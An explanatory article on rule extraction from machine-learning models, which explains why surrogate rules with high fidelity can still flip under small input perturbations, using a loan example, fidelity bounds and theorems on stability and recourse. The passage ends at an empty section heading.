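# Fidelity and robustness of extracted rules: why faithful explanations change under small input perturbations, and how this is measured

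## What are extracted rules, and what does it mean for them to be faithful or robust?

Rule extraction explains a machine-learning model, such as a neural network or a large collection of decision trees, by fitting if-then rules that imitate how it maps inputs to a class or score. The rules form a second, simpler model that a person can read and that mostly gives the same outputs. The usual measure of success is fidelity, the share of inputs on which the rules and the model agree. High fidelity does not guarantee that the rules are stable. Rules that match the model on 95 inputs out of 100 can still change their output when one number in an input changes slightly, even if the model's output stays the same.

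People extract rules because the more accurate models are often harder to read. In *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, Craven and Shavlik gave two reasons for wanting a readable version. Designers and users must understand how a system reaches its decisions before they can be confident in it, and the system may have picked up relationships in the data that nobody had noticed. Extracting a readable model from a network can also give better accuracy than training one directly on the data. On their heart-disease data, a decision tree that imitated a neural network classified 81.8 percent of test cases correctly, compared with 71.0 percent for a standard decision-tree learner and 84.5 percent for the network itself.

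### How extraction works

In its simplest form, the procedure doesn't require looking inside the model. It starts with a set of inputs, usually the ones used to train the model. The model is run on each input, and its answer replaces the true label. An ordinary learning algorithm then fits a decision tree or a set of rules to the relabelled data.

Rule extraction produces a surrogate, a simpler model fitted to imitate another model's outputs. A rule predicts a class when all of its conditions on the features hold, and a rule set is several rules that together act as a surrogate. A decision tree also counts as a rule set, since each path from its root to a leaf is a rule.

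Because the model can label any input, the supply of data is unlimited. An ordinary tree learner runs short of training examples towards the bottom of the tree. TREPAN, Craven and Shavlik's algorithm, avoids this by generating new inputs that satisfy all the conditions on the path so far and using the network to label them. In their experiments, it considered at least 1,000 cases before choosing each split. *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction* (Bastani, Kim and Bastani, 2017) first estimates where real inputs tend to lie, then draws new ones from that estimate. REFNE, a cruder method described and tested in *A Quantitative Evaluation of Global, Rule-Based Explanations of Post-Hoc, Model Agnostic Methods* (Vilone and Longo, 2021), picks each feature's value at random across its range. These random inputs may include combinations that no real person has, and the surrogate then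 uses some of its few rules to imitate the model on those combinations.

Another method reads the rules off the network's internal weights. *NN2Rules* (Lal and Mithal, 2022) does this for small networks with categorical inputs, and its rules match the network on every input by construction. Matching the network exactly takes many rules. For a network that predicts whether a person earns over $50,000, it took 12,802. Keeping only the 553 rules that applied to at least one training case still gave 99.2 percent agreement with the network.

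All the surrogates so far are global, meaning that one rule set stands in for the model on all inputs. Bastani and colleagues prefer this because a data scientist can inspect a single tree instead of checking explanations of individual predictions one at a time. A local surrogate covers only the surroundings of one input. The best-known local method is LIME. As Bouyahia and Kalogeratos (2026) describe it in *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees*, LIME randomly perturbs the input many times, queries the model on the results, gives more weight to those nearer the original, and fits a simple model to the weighted answers. Another local method, Anchors, returns a single rule that the input satisfies. According to *MAnchors* (2025), the rule's precision must exceed a chosen threshold with high probability, where precision is the share of inputs satisfying the rule that the model gives the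 same class as the original input. Among rules that pass, Anchors looks for the one that applies to the most inputs.

### A loan example

Suppose a bank's model decides on loans from two features, income and debt, both in thousands. It approves an applicant when

income > 30 + 2 × debt

and refuses otherwise. An extraction returns two rules:

- Rule 1: IF income > 40 AND debt ≤ 10 THEN approve.
- Rule 2: IF income > 60 AND debt > 10 THEN approve.

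The rule set refuses everyone else. Every applicant meets the debt condition of exactly one rule. That rule can explain either an approval or a refusal, because the applicant is approved only if they also meet its income condition.

A rule with conditions like these covers a rectangle in the space of features. *Consistent Sufficient Explanations and Minimal Local Rules* (Amoukou and Brunel, 2021) defines local rules this way. In the loan example, the model's boundary is a slanted line. Two rectangles can only follow that line in steps, and the errors occur in the corners of the steps.

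Coverage is the share of inputs that satisfy the conditions of a rule, or of at least one rule in a rule set. If incomes are spread evenly from 0 to 100 and debts evenly and independently from 0 to 20, rule 1 covers 30 percent of applicants and rule 2 covers 20 percent, so the rule set covers half. The other half are refused by default. Some extraction methods have no default, so low coverage also lowers their scores on other measures, such as fidelity. On data about the flight stages of a space shuttle, Vilone and Longo found that REFNE's rules covered 19.1 percent of inputs and agreed with the network on 18.7 percent, so they nearly always matched the network where they applied.

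### Fidelity

For a surrogate g, a model f and n test inputs x₁, …, xₙ drawn from a stated distribution,

fidelity = (1/n) × (number of inputs xᵢ for which g(xᵢ) = f(xᵢ)).

We can calculate fidelity exactly in the loan example. For debts up to 10, the model's income threshold rises from 30 to 50, while rule 1's threshold stays at 40. For larger debts, the model's threshold rises from 50 to 70, while rule 2's stays at 60. The model and the rules disagree in four triangles with an area of 25 each, out of a total area of 100 × 20 = 2,000. Fidelity is therefore 95 percent.

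That figure depends on the population as much as on the rules. If incomes ran only from 30 to 70, the same four triangles would lie in a total area of 800, and fidelity would be 87.5 percent. Fidelity also depends on how many rules one is willing to read. *ReasonX* (2026) fits a tree three levels deep to a boosted-tree model of income and reaches 92.1 percent. A deeper tree would score higher, but its rules would be longer.

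Fidelity is different from accuracy, which is the share of inputs that a model classifies correctly. Suppose the model and the rules both refuse an applicant with an income of 30 and a debt of 5 who would in fact have repaid. Both are wrong, but the case still counts in favour of fidelity because they agree. A good surrogate copies the model's errors too, which is why Burger (2026), in *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI*, wants fidelity and accuracy assessed separately. In the prostate-cancer results of Bastani and colleagues, a random forest, which is a model that combines many trees, scored only 0.749 against the true diagnoses on F1, a measure that balances missed cases against false alarms and has a maximum of 1. The tree they extracted from it scored 0.900 against the forest's own answers, so it copied the forest fairly well even though the forest was mediocre at diagnosis.

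A surrogate can also match a network's outputs closely but lose the network's predictive advantage over simpler models. Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, trained a neural network to predict medical insurance costs and fitted a linear surrogate to it. This surrogate is a weighted sum of features rather than a set of rules, but the same reasoning applies to rules. The surrogate accounted for 92 percent of the variation in the network's outputs but only 67 percent of the variation in the true costs, less than the 78 percent for a linear model trained directly on the data.

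A surrogate with high fidelity also doesn't necessarily copy the model's errors. Lal and Mithal fitted a tree to a network's predictions of whether cars were acceptable to buyers. The tree agreed with the network on 95.1 percent of test cars, but on only 38.5 percent of the cars that the network got wrong. The network erred on only about 4 percent of cars, so the second figure is based on few cases. Still, anyone using the tree to find out why the network made mistakes would have got the wrong explanation for most of them.

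A surrogate can also match a model's outputs for different reasons. Lakkaraju, Arsov and Bastani (2020) prove this in *Robust and Stable Black Box Explanations* with an example of two perfectly correlated features. The model predicts yes when the second feature is at least zero, and the surrogate predicts yes when the first is at least zero. The surrogate has 100 percent fidelity but uses a feature that the model never uses. In *A Unified Approach to Extract Interpretable Rules from Tree Ensembles*, Bonasera and Carrizosa (2024) therefore separate external fidelity, which is agreement on predictions, from internal fidelity, which is agreement on how those predictions are made. A common test of internal fidelity is to rank the features by importance in both the surrogate and the model, then compare the rankings. *Towards consistency of rule-based explainer and black box model* (2024) also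 checks decisions and important attributes in separate experiments. Below, "fidelity" alone means agreement on predictions.

### Four properties under two names

"Robustness" and "stability" have no settled meaning in this literature. In *Unifying VXAI*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025) reviewed 362 sources on evaluating explanations, found the usage inconsistent and avoided both words as names for their own criteria. In *Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data* (2026), stability means that similar inputs get the same explanation. Bouyahia and Kalogeratos call that property "regularity" and use "stability" for agreement between repeated runs on one input. *Metafeatures-based Rule-Extraction for Classifiers on Behavioral and Textual Data* (2020) calls an explanation unstable if small changes in the data alter it a great deal.

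| Property | What changes | What should stay the same | Names elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output robustness | One input, slightly, with the model's class unchanged | The class that a fixed rule set gives | Robustness (Vilone and Longo) |
| Explanation stability | One input, slightly | The rule offered as the explanation | Continuity (Dembinsky and colleagues); regularity (Bouyahia and Kalogeratos) |
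| Repeatability | The extraction run: its random seed or its data | The rules that come out | Consistency (Dembinsky and colleagues); stability (Bouyahia and Kalogeratos) |
| Perturbed fidelity | The inputs used to measure fidelity | Agreement between surrogate and model | Robustness to distribution shift (Lakkaraju and colleagues) |

A slight change of this kind is called a perturbation. It may be random, or the worst change someone can find within a stated distance. The loan example shows that each property can fail while the others hold.

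Start with output robustness. An applicant has an income of 39 and a debt of 8, and both the model and the rule set refuse. Raise the income to 41. The model still refuses, since it demands 46, but rule 1 now approves. The explanation has not moved to another rule: rule 1 decides the case before and after. Perturbed fidelity does not register the problem either. Add 2 to every applicant's income and fidelity is still exactly 95 percent, because all the mismatches lie at incomes between 30 and 70 and the population still spans that range evenly. And a second extraction could perfectly well return the same two rules. (A stricter test of explanation stability, one that treats the predicted class as part of the explanation, would count this flip as a failure too.)

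Explanation stability fails for a different applicant, with an income of 70 and a debt of 10. Rule 1 approves this applicant at a debt of 10, and rule 2 does at a debt of 11. The model approves in both cases, so output robustness holds, and adding 1 to every debt in the population lowers fidelity only from 95 to 94.9 percent. But if the applicant asks what income was necessary, the answer is 40 in the first case and 60 in the second.

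For repeatability, suppose the bank runs the extraction again with another random seed and gets a tree that splits on income first. Its approval rules are

- IF income > 60 THEN approve.
- IF income > 40 AND income ≤ 60 AND debt ≤ 10 THEN approve.

These rules give every possible applicant the same class as the original pair, so both sets have the same fidelity and output robustness on any population, perturbed or not. But for an applicant with an income of 80 and a debt of 5, the approval rule from the first run uses income and debt, while the one from the second run uses income alone. Within either run, this applicant's near neighbours all get the same rule, so explanation stability holds at that point too, and the difference shows up only when the two runs are compared.

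Perturbed fidelity can fall even when the rule set's answers are stable under small changes. Suppose the bank opens a branch where every applicant has a debt of 9 and an income between 42 and 44. Rule 1 approves them all, but the model refuses them all because it requires an income of 48, so fidelity falls from 95 percent to zero. If an applicant's income, debt or both change by 1, the rule set still approves, the model still refuses, and rule 1 is still the explanation. Extracting the rules again from the original population could also return the same pair. A bank that tested only whether small changes flip the rule set's answer would miss this failure.

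## What does a high average fidelity leave unsaid?

Fidelity is an average, so it depends on how often each kind of input turns up in the test data. Split the inputs into regions that do not overlap, A₁ to A_K, and

fidelity = (share of inputs in A₁) × (fidelity in A₁) + … + (share of inputs in A_K) × (fidelity in A_K).

In the loan example, 40 percent of applicants have incomes between 30 and 70, and the rules agree with the model on 87.5 percent of them. They agree on everyone else, so average fidelity is 0.4 × 87.5 + 0.6 × 100 = 95 percent. The bank could raise that figure by testing the same rules on more applicants with incomes below 30 or above 70. Fidelity fell to zero at the new branch because all its applicants came from one of the triangles where the rules and the model disagree.

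### A threshold that is slightly off

Suppose a single feature x is spread evenly from 0 to 1. The model predicts yes when x is above 0.50, and the extracted rule is IF x > 0.53 THEN yes, ELSE no. The two disagree only between 0.50 and 0.53, so fidelity is 97 percent.

If x changes by at most 0.02, the rule can flip for inputs between 0.51 and 0.55, but the model can flip only for inputs between 0.48 and 0.52. So for inputs between 0.52 and 0.55, 3 percent of the total, the change can flip the rule but not the model. At 0.54, for example, both predict yes, so the fidelity test counts the input as a success. If that input drops to 0.525, the rule predicts no, although the input is still 0.025 above the model's threshold. The fidelity test counts two-thirds of the inputs in this 3 percent as successes.

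Output robustness, as defined earlier, fails for slightly more inputs, 4 percent in total. It covers every perturbation that leaves the model's class unchanged, so it also fails for inputs between 0.51 and 0.52. For these inputs, the model's class can change only if x falls, so a rise in x can flip the rule's class while the model's stays the same.

The two kinds of failure are about the same size with one misplaced threshold, but they can differ greatly. A second rule set could match the model except in 30 strips, each 0.001 wide and evenly spaced from 0 to 1. Its fidelity is also 97 percent. But the strips are only 0.033 apart, so every input is within 0.017 of one on its own side of the model's threshold. A change of at most 0.02 can therefore flip these rules for every input while the model's class stays the same. With one misplaced threshold, such a change can flip the rules for only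 4 percent of inputs. The second rule set is contrived, since nobody would want to read so many exceptions, but it shows that rules with the same fidelity can differ widely in robustness.

### Where the disagreements fall

Johansson, Löfström and Ståhl (2022) point out in *Well-Calibrated Rule Extractors* that a single fidelity figure gives the average rate of disagreement but doesn't show whether the rules will match the model on a particular input. They extracted a decision tree from a neural network that predicts whether a molecule inhibits an enzyme involved in human metabolism, then used held-out data to give each rule a range for its fidelity. One rule, with a single condition on how the molecule dissolves in water, had a range of 96.1 to 100 percent. Another rule from the same tree had a range of 45.1 to 65.6 percent, which is not much better than chance.

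A rule's fidelity on the data used to extract it can overstate its fidelity on new cases. Johansson and colleagues extracted trees from networks on 25 benchmark data sets, where fidelity on new cases averaged 88 percent. They estimated each rule's fidelity from how often the network agreed with it on the training cases it covered. These estimates were 6 percentage points too high on average, and 19 points too high on a small set of sonar readings. Correcting them with held-out data brought the average error below 1 point.

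Disagreements can also be concentrated in one group of people. In *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*, Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022) compared fidelity across groups defined by sex or race on four data sets. The largest gap for a decision-tree surrogate was on a network that predicts whether law students pass the bar exam, where fidelity for the worst-served of five racial groups was 11.5 points below the average. For LIME on the same network, the gap was 21.4 points, although its overall fidelity was above 85 percent. On data about reoffending, however, the gap for tree surrogates was under 1 point. The worst-served group was not always the smallest, so checking only minorities would have missed some of the gaps. The gaps mostly remained when Balagopalan and colleagues refitted the trees on data with equal numbers from each group.

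### Close to the input being explained

A local surrogate has the same problem on a smaller scale. Its fidelity is usually an average over samples around the explained input, and most of those samples may be some distance from that input.

Burger measured how much this matters. He used logistic and linear models as surrogates rather than rules, so his numbers do not carry over to rule sets, but the averaging works the same way. He trained a neural network on 2,000 points forming two interlocking half-moons, then picked 50 inputs near the network's boundary, where it gave a probability between 0.49 and 0.51. Around each input he drew 3,000 random samples to fit a logistic surrogate and another 4,500 to test it, using noise with a standard deviation of 1 in each of the two features. He measured disagreement as the squared difference between the network's probability and the surrogate's, averaged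 over the test samples.

| Distance from the explained input | Share of samples | Squared disagreement | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 0.3 | 4.3% | 0.1094 | 0.258 |
| 0.3 to 0.7 | 17.4% | 0.0838 | 0.580 |
| 0.7 or more | 78.3% | 0.0437 | 0.795 |
| All samples | 100% | 0.0536 | 0.742 |

Disagreement near the explained input was about twice the overall figure. This barely affects the overall figure of 0.0536, because the nearest region has a weight of only 4.3 percent and contributes less than 0.005 to it. At the explained inputs, where the network's probability was about 0.5, the surrogate was off by 0.19 on average.

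The last column compares the surrogate with a constant prediction, the network's average probability. A skill of 1 means perfect agreement with the network, and 0 means no improvement on the constant. Overall, the surrogate's error is about three-quarters lower than the constant's, but near the explained input it is only about a quarter lower. The same comparison is also useful for rules, because if a model refuses 95 percent of applicants, a rule set that refuses everyone has a fidelity of 95 percent.

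Burger chose inputs near the boundary, and the gap may be smaller elsewhere. But his problem had only two features. With ten features and the same noise, fewer than two samples in a billion would land within 0.3 of the explained input, so the average would contain almost no evidence about that region.

Laugel, Renard and colleagues (2018), in *Defining Locality for Surrogates in Post-hoc Interpretablity*, had earlier found the same pattern for LIME, using half-moon data and a random forest. They scored three LIME explanations inside circles of increasing size around the explained input, and the explanations agreed with the forest clearly less in the small circles than in the large ones. They attributed this to sampling, because the version of LIME they tested drew its samples from across the whole data range. Giving nearer samples more weight did not stop the fitted line from following the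 overall shape of the boundary. Sampling around the nearest part of the boundary worked better, raising the average score close to the explained inputs from 0.67 to 0.85 (out of 1) on a credit data set.

### Inputs that the test never draws

Weighting the test inputs does not help with inputs that are missing from the test. *Axiomatic Characterisations of Sample-based Explainers* (2024) notes that for any model and data set, some decision tree matches the model on every point, by overfitting if necessary, but may still disagree with it on other inputs. Perfect fidelity on the data used for extraction is therefore always achievable and is no evidence of fidelity on other inputs. According to the survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026), most surrogates in use have to agree with the model only on a finite set of inputs, and those that equal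 the model on every input form a separate class.

Testing on held-out data exposes overfitting, but the held-out inputs normally come from the same population as the rest. Eshbaugh tested a surrogate on a different population. He trained a network to predict Californian house prices using only the middle 80 percent of areas by income, then fitted a linear surrogate to the network. The surrogate accounted for about 65 percent of the variation in the network's outputs both within that range and in the richest tenth of areas, but only 29 percent in the poorest tenth. Moving outside the original range therefore does not always reduce fidelity, and the original figure did not show at which end it would fall.

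Testing on random perturbations of real inputs can cover more cases, but many of the perturbed inputs may be impossible. Burger added normally distributed noise to five numerical features in the records of 250 people from the Adult data, a US census extract often used to predict income. About 73 percent of the resulting records broke a physical constraint, usually because capital gains or losses had become negative. A fidelity average over these records would therefore mostly describe people who cannot exist. Many people have neither gains nor losses, and noise pushes each of those zeros below zero half the time, so three-quarters of their perturbed records have at least one impossible value. Noise that preserved the correlations between features did no better, but drawing from the 150 most similar real records produced no violations. With a different set of six features, which left out capital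 gains and losses, LIME's own sampling broke the constraints in only 0.2 percent of cases.

### Agreement through the wrong feature

An explanation can have perfect fidelity on one population and not on another. In an example from Lakkaraju and colleagues, the model checks only whether x₂ ≥ 0 and the explanation checks only whether x₁ ≥ 0, but the two features are always equal in the data. A larger test sample from the same population would not expose the mistake.

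Everything depends on the correlation. If both features follow a normal distribution with mean zero and have correlation ρ, the explanation agrees with the model on a share of inputs equal to

1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π.

Fidelity is 95.5 percent when the correlation between the features is 0.99, 90 percent when it is 0.95, and 50 percent when the features are independent. A small change to a single feature can also make the explanation and the model disagree. If both features start at 0.1, lowering x₁ to −0.1 flips the explanation's output but not the model's, and lowering x₂ instead does the reverse.

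This explanation lacks internal fidelity, which Bonasera and Carrizosa describe as notably hard to assess. This is a practical concern, since people often want an explanation because the population is about to change. Lakkaraju and colleagues give the example of users judging whether a model would transfer well from one hospital to another. An explanation based on the wrong feature could mislead them, even if it matched the model perfectly on the first hospital's patients.

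In *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (2025), models that chose a sequence of actions behaved identically in one setting while relying on different features. Their behaviour diverged when the setting changed.

Burger's last experiment suggests that explanations also differ this way in ordinary data, where most features are not perfectly correlated, at least for linear surrogates. He explained the predictions of a random forest for 250 people, using a model that predicted income from six features of the Adult data. For each person he fitted LIME's linear surrogate to several sets of 1,500 samples based on similar real records. One set kept those records intact and served as the reference, and another was a fresh draw of the same kind. In the others he shuffled some or all of the features separately, which kept each feature's values but broke the links between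 features.

He then tested every surrogate against the forest on the same 50 held-out people. The average squared disagreement stayed between 0.0064 and 0.0066, but the explanations changed more. A fresh draw alone changed the most important feature in 8 percent of cases. Shuffling the numerical features changed it in 16.4 percent, shuffling the categorical ones in 17.6 percent, and shuffling everything in 20.4 percent. At the explained inputs, the surrogates fitted to shuffled data were slightly closer to the forest than the reference was, so fidelity is no reason to prefer the reference explanation.

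LIME's default sampling was an exception. It changed the most important feature in 90 percent of cases, but disagreement also rose, to 0.0172, so a fidelity test would have detected a difference here. Default sampling differs from the other procedures in several ways, and Burger does not attribute the result to any one of them.

None of these surrogates was meant to deceive anyone, but *How do I fool you?* (2019) shows that an explanation can have perfect fidelity and still mislead, whether deliberately or not.

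### What fidelity does guarantee

Fidelity is still worth having, because it limits how often the rules can flip on their own. Write f for the model, g for the rule set, x for an input and x′ for its perturbed version. Suppose the rules flip and the model does not, so that g(x) ≠ g(x′) but f(x) = f(x′). Could the rules have agreed with the model both times? If they had, then

g(x) = f(x) = f(x′) = g(x′),

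and the rules would not have flipped. So they disagree with the model on x, on x′ or on both. The chance that at least one of two events happens is never more than the sum of their chances, which gives

P(rules flip, model does not) ≤ P(g(x) ≠ f(x)) + P(g(x′) ≠ f(x′)).

The right-hand side is the sum of the infidelity (1 minus fidelity) on the original inputs and the infidelity on the perturbed ones. If fidelity is 97 percent on the originals and 96 percent on the perturbed inputs, the rules' prediction changes while the model's stays the same in at most 3 + 4 = 7 percent of cases. This bound holds for any number of classes and any kind of perturbation.

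The bound can be loose. In the threshold example, suppose x changes by a random amount, uniform between −0.02 and 0.02. Infidelity is 3 percent before and after the change, so the bound is 6 percent, but the rule's output changes while the model's stays the same only 1 percent of the time. For the rule set with 30 strips, the same noise causes this about 5.8 percent of the time, so the two fidelity figures alone cannot guarantee a much tighter bound.

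Both terms are needed. In the correlated-features example the first term is zero, but that does not by itself limit how often the explanation can flip alone. Suppose both features have a standard deviation of 1, and independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 is added to each. The noise breaks the perfect correlation, and infidelity on the perturbed inputs is 4.5 percent. The explanation can therefore flip alone in at most 4.5 percent of cases. Finding this limit requires measuring fidelity again on the noisy inputs, which takes more queries to the model but no true labels.

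Lakkaraju and colleagues prove a similar bound for models that output scores. Suppose the gap between the explanation's score and the model's averages at most ε, even under the worst allowed perturbation of each input. Then a small change to any single feature moves the two scores by amounts that differ by at most 2ε on average, because the average gap is at most ε for the original inputs and at most ε for the changed ones.

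### Random noise and the worst case

The bound is useful for random noise because anyone can measure the second term by sampling the noise. If someone searches for the worst change to each input, the inequality still holds, but the second term becomes the infidelity on inputs chosen to make the rules fail, which an ordinary fidelity test does not estimate. In the example with 30 strips, random noise lands in a strip about 3 percent of the time. A search can move every input that starts outside a strip into one, so the second term rises from 3 to 97 percent. Adding the 3 percent that start inside a strip gives a bound of 100 percent, which is also the true figure.

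Lakkaraju and colleagues prove that applying the worst single shift to every input never reduces average fidelity more than giving each input its own worst shift. They use the loss of fidelity under individual shifts as the target when fitting robust explanations. For the strips, no single shift raises infidelity above 3 percent, while individual shifts of at most 0.02 raise it to 100 percent. Two fidelity measurements are therefore enough for a bank worried about random typing errors, but not for one worried about applicants adjusting their own figures.

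With many features, the worst case can be bad even when the rule set is not contrived. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) explain why in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, though they study a classifier's errors rather than disagreements between two models. Adding normal noise with standard deviation σ to each of n features typically moves an input about σ√n from the original. If a linear classifier errs on 1 percent of these noisy inputs, its nearest error is 2.33σ from the original, however many features there are. With σ = 0.1 and three features, typical noise has a length of 0.17, which is less than the distance of 0.23 to the nearest error. With 3,072 features, as in a small colour image, typical noise has a length of 5.54 but the nearest error is still 0.23 away, so a change less than a twentieth as long as the noise can cause an error if it points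 in the right direction.

The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, a theorem about normal distributions, limits how far noisy inputs can typically be from an error, whatever the shape of the error region. If a share μ of noisy inputs are errors, with μ below one half, then at least half of all noisy inputs lie within −σΦ⁻¹(μ) of an error, where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. For a given μ, a curved boundary can't raise this limit above the distance for a flat one. On real image classifiers, Ford and colleagues found distances close to those given by the formula for a linear model.

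The theorem applies to any set of inputs, including the set on which a surrogate and a model disagree. If fidelity under the noise is 97 percent, at least half of the noisy inputs lie within 1.88σ of a disagreement. With two classes, going from agreement to disagreement means that either the rules or the model changed class, so not all of these are flips of the rules. The effect is also weaker for tables than for images. With ten numerical columns, typical noise has a length of about 3.2σ, so the nearest disagreement is often closer than the noise, but by a factor of less than two. This kind of noise can't be added to categorical columns, such as occupation.

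## Why do rules flip under small changes to the input?

A condition in a rule is either true or false, even when the input is close to the threshold. Incomes of 40.01 and 90 both satisfy "income > 40", but an income of 39.99 does not. A tiny change to an input near the threshold can therefore change whether the condition holds.

The margin of an input is the size of the smallest change to it that alters whether it satisfies a rule, or what a rule set predicts for it. Here, the size of a change is the largest amount by which any one feature moves. For an input that satisfies a rule, the margin is the distance to the nearest threshold, because breaking one condition is enough to leave the rule. An input outside the rule must meet every condition to enter, so its margin depends on the condition it misses by most.

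A rule can have a very different margin from the rule set it belongs to. In the loan example, the applicant with an income of 70 and a debt of 10 stops satisfying rule 1 if debt rises at all, so rule 1's margin is zero. But rule 2 still approves the applicant until income also falls to 60, a drop of 10, so the margin of the rule set's prediction is 10.

The bank's model has a margin too. For the applicant with an income of 39 and a debt of 8, the rule set's prediction changes once income rises by just over 1. The model's prediction changes only once income rises and debt falls by just over 2.33 each. Wherever the rules' margin is smaller than the model's, some change to the input flips the rules' prediction but not the model's.

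### Longer rules have smaller margins

If features vary independently and evenly from 0 to 1, a rule that requires ten of them to be at most 0.9 covers 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 percent, of inputs. Raising a single, freely chosen feature by 0.02 can move a covered input outside the rule if at least one of the ten features is above 0.88. This is true of about 20 percent of covered inputs, because the chance that all ten features are at most 0.88 is (0.88/0.9)¹⁰, or about 80 percent.

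The share grows quickly with the number of conditions:

| Conditions | Coverage | Covered inputs that a rise of 0.02 in one feature can remove | Median margin of covered inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 2.2% | 0.45 |
| 5 | 59% | 10.6% | 0.12 |
| 10 | 35% | 20.1% | 0.06 |
| 20 | 12% | 36.2% | 0.03 |
| 50 | 0.5% | 67.5% | 0.01 |

Each condition added to a rule is another threshold that an input may be close to, so a small change is more likely to push the input out of the rule. Adding conditions also reduces coverage, but this is not the main cause. If the thresholds are adjusted so that every rule covers 35 percent of inputs, the share of covered inputs that a small change can push out still rises from 5.7 percent with one condition to 64 percent with fifty.

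The share of covered inputs that stop satisfying the rule also depends on the kind of perturbation. If one of the ten features, chosen at random, rises by 0.02, 2.2 percent of them do. If every feature changes by its own random amount between −0.02 and 0.02, 5.4 percent do.

When a changed input no longer satisfies its rule, the explanation always changes, but the output changes only if the new rule predicts a different class. A deeper tree may therefore have higher fidelity but less stable explanations, since its rules have more conditions.

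Rules from local methods can also flip because these methods choose a rule separately for each input. When Anchors estimates precision on samples around the input, a small change to the input can lower a rule's precision from 95.1 to 94.9 percent. If the threshold is 95 percent, a rule about quite different features may then replace it. A tree refitted for each input can also give a different rule when two splits are nearly tied.

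### Why some flips are unavoidable

Better thresholds can reduce the number of inputs with small margins, but they cannot remove every flip. In practice, inputs form a connected space when gradual changes can turn any input into any other without passing through an impossible one. If every input in such a space has a neighbourhood, however small, in which the explainer returns the same rule, then the explainer must return one rule for all inputs.

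To see why, imagine two applicants, Ann and Ben, who get different rules, and suppose Ann's figures change gradually into Ben's. The explainer returns Ann's rule over a first stretch, which ends at some point. Just before that point it still returns Ann's rule, but at the point, or arbitrarily soon after it, it returns a different one. Every neighbourhood of the point therefore contains inputs with different rules, which contradicts the assumption.

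Any explainer that gives two different rules must switch between them somewhere under an arbitrarily small change to the input. The same is true of the classes that a model assigns. The number of inputs near a switch can differ greatly between extraction methods.

The argument fails when the inputs have gaps between them. If no applicant has an income between 45 and 55, every applicant is at least 5 away from a threshold at 50. Purely categorical inputs are an extreme case, since the smallest change is to replace one category with another. Even then, if a series of single replacements can turn any input into any other, an explainer that uses two rules must give different rules to some pair of inputs that differ in only one feature. In *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018) compared each record in a categorical dataset on reoffending with similar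 real records instead of slightly altered copies.

When a table mixes numbers and categories, its input space has a separate connected piece for each combination of categories. An explainer can therefore give employed and self-employed applicants different rules without the rule switching inside any one piece. Within each group, the argument still applies to income and debt.

Under this argument, two rules also count as different if their thresholds differ at all. A local explainer could give each applicant the exact income that the model requires at their debt, which is 46 at a debt of 8 and 46.2 at a debt of 8.1. The threshold in this rule changes gradually, whereas any change in the set of features that a rule mentions is abrupt.

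With LIME's default settings for tabular data, explanations can change abruptly at points unrelated to the model. LIME divides each numerical feature into four bins with equal numbers of training cases. For each sample, it picks a bin at random for every feature and draws a value from that bin. It then fits a linear surrogate that uses only whether each sampled value falls in the same bin as the explained input's value. Garreau and von Luxburg (2020) proved in *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* that with many samples the explanation depends only on the input's bins, so it is stable until the input crosses a bin boundary and can then be completely different. If incomes in the training data are spread evenly from 0 to 100, the boundaries are at 25, 50 and 75, whatever thresholds the model uses.

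### Explanations that tell people what to change

An attribution method gives each feature a number instead of returning a rule, and numbers can change gradually. However, Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven (2022) proved in *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust* that for some continuous models, no attribution method can both avoid sudden jumps and offer recourse. An explanation offers recourse if it shows a person what they can change to get a better outcome.

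Their definition of recourse is lenient. A person can change their input by at most a distance δ and wants a gain of at least τ. If some allowed change achieves this, the attributions must point in the direction of any one such change, but their size doesn't matter. If none does, the attributions can be anything. The theorem covers any goal that depends only on the model's outputs before and after the change, as long as some change in output would meet the goal and an unchanged output would not. It also requires that the inputs can vary by more than δ.

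The idea of the proof needs only one feature and the model f(x) = x². Suppose a person can move by up to 2 and wants to raise the output by at least 1. Moving left by 2 raises it by

(x − 2)² − x² = 4 − 4x,

which is at least 1 when x ≤ 0.75. By symmetry, moving right works when x ≥ −0.75. Below −0.75, only a move to the left works, so the attribution must be negative. Above 0.75, it must be positive. A continuous attribution would have to pass through zero somewhere between −0.75 and 0.75, but a zero points nowhere, and recourse is available throughout that range. So no attribution can meet both requirements.

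If the person could move by only 0.5, the conflict would disappear. Moving left would work only from starting points at or below −0.75, and moving right only from those at or above 0.75, so the attribution could pass through zero between them, where neither move is enough. For other goals, the full proof replaces x² with a function shaped like a flat-bottomed valley, and for inputs with several features it places the valley along a line.

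An explainer whose rules tell some people to "lower x" and others to "raise x" must switch between the two somewhere. It can switch safely between −0.75 and 0.75, where both pieces of advice work. If it switched elsewhere, or never switched, some people would get advice that fails.

Fokkema and colleagues also identify models that avoid the conflict. In one case, the model's approved inputs form a convex region, meaning that a straight line between any two of them stays inside the region. The nearest approved input is then unique and moves gradually as the applicant's figures change. The bank's model has a convex approved region because it approves everyone on one side of a straight line, but the approved region of the rules extracted from it has a step, so it is not convex.

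Two applicants each have a debt of 18, but one has an income of 51 and the other 53. Under the rules, the smallest change that gets the first applicant approved is paying off 8 of debt, while for the second it is earning just over 7 more. Paying off the debt would also get the first applicant approved by the model, which requires an income of 50 at a debt of 10, but the increase in income would not be enough for the second, because the model requires 66 at a debt of 18. The extraction introduced this jump in the advice. Under the model itself, the nearest approval in straight-line distance changes only slightly, from about 3 more income and 6 less debt for the first applicant to 2.6 more income and 5.2 less debt for the second.

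Fokkema and colleagues suggest that an explanation could list several options. Under the rules, the first applicant would see "pay off 8 or earn 9 more" and the second "pay off 8 or earn 7 more", so the list changes gradually. If an explainer can offer only one option, Fokkema and colleagues would put recourse ahead of robustness. They also warn that jumps matter even if the boundary where they happen has no area, because everyone near it has a close neighbour with a very different explanation.

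### When a flip is a fault

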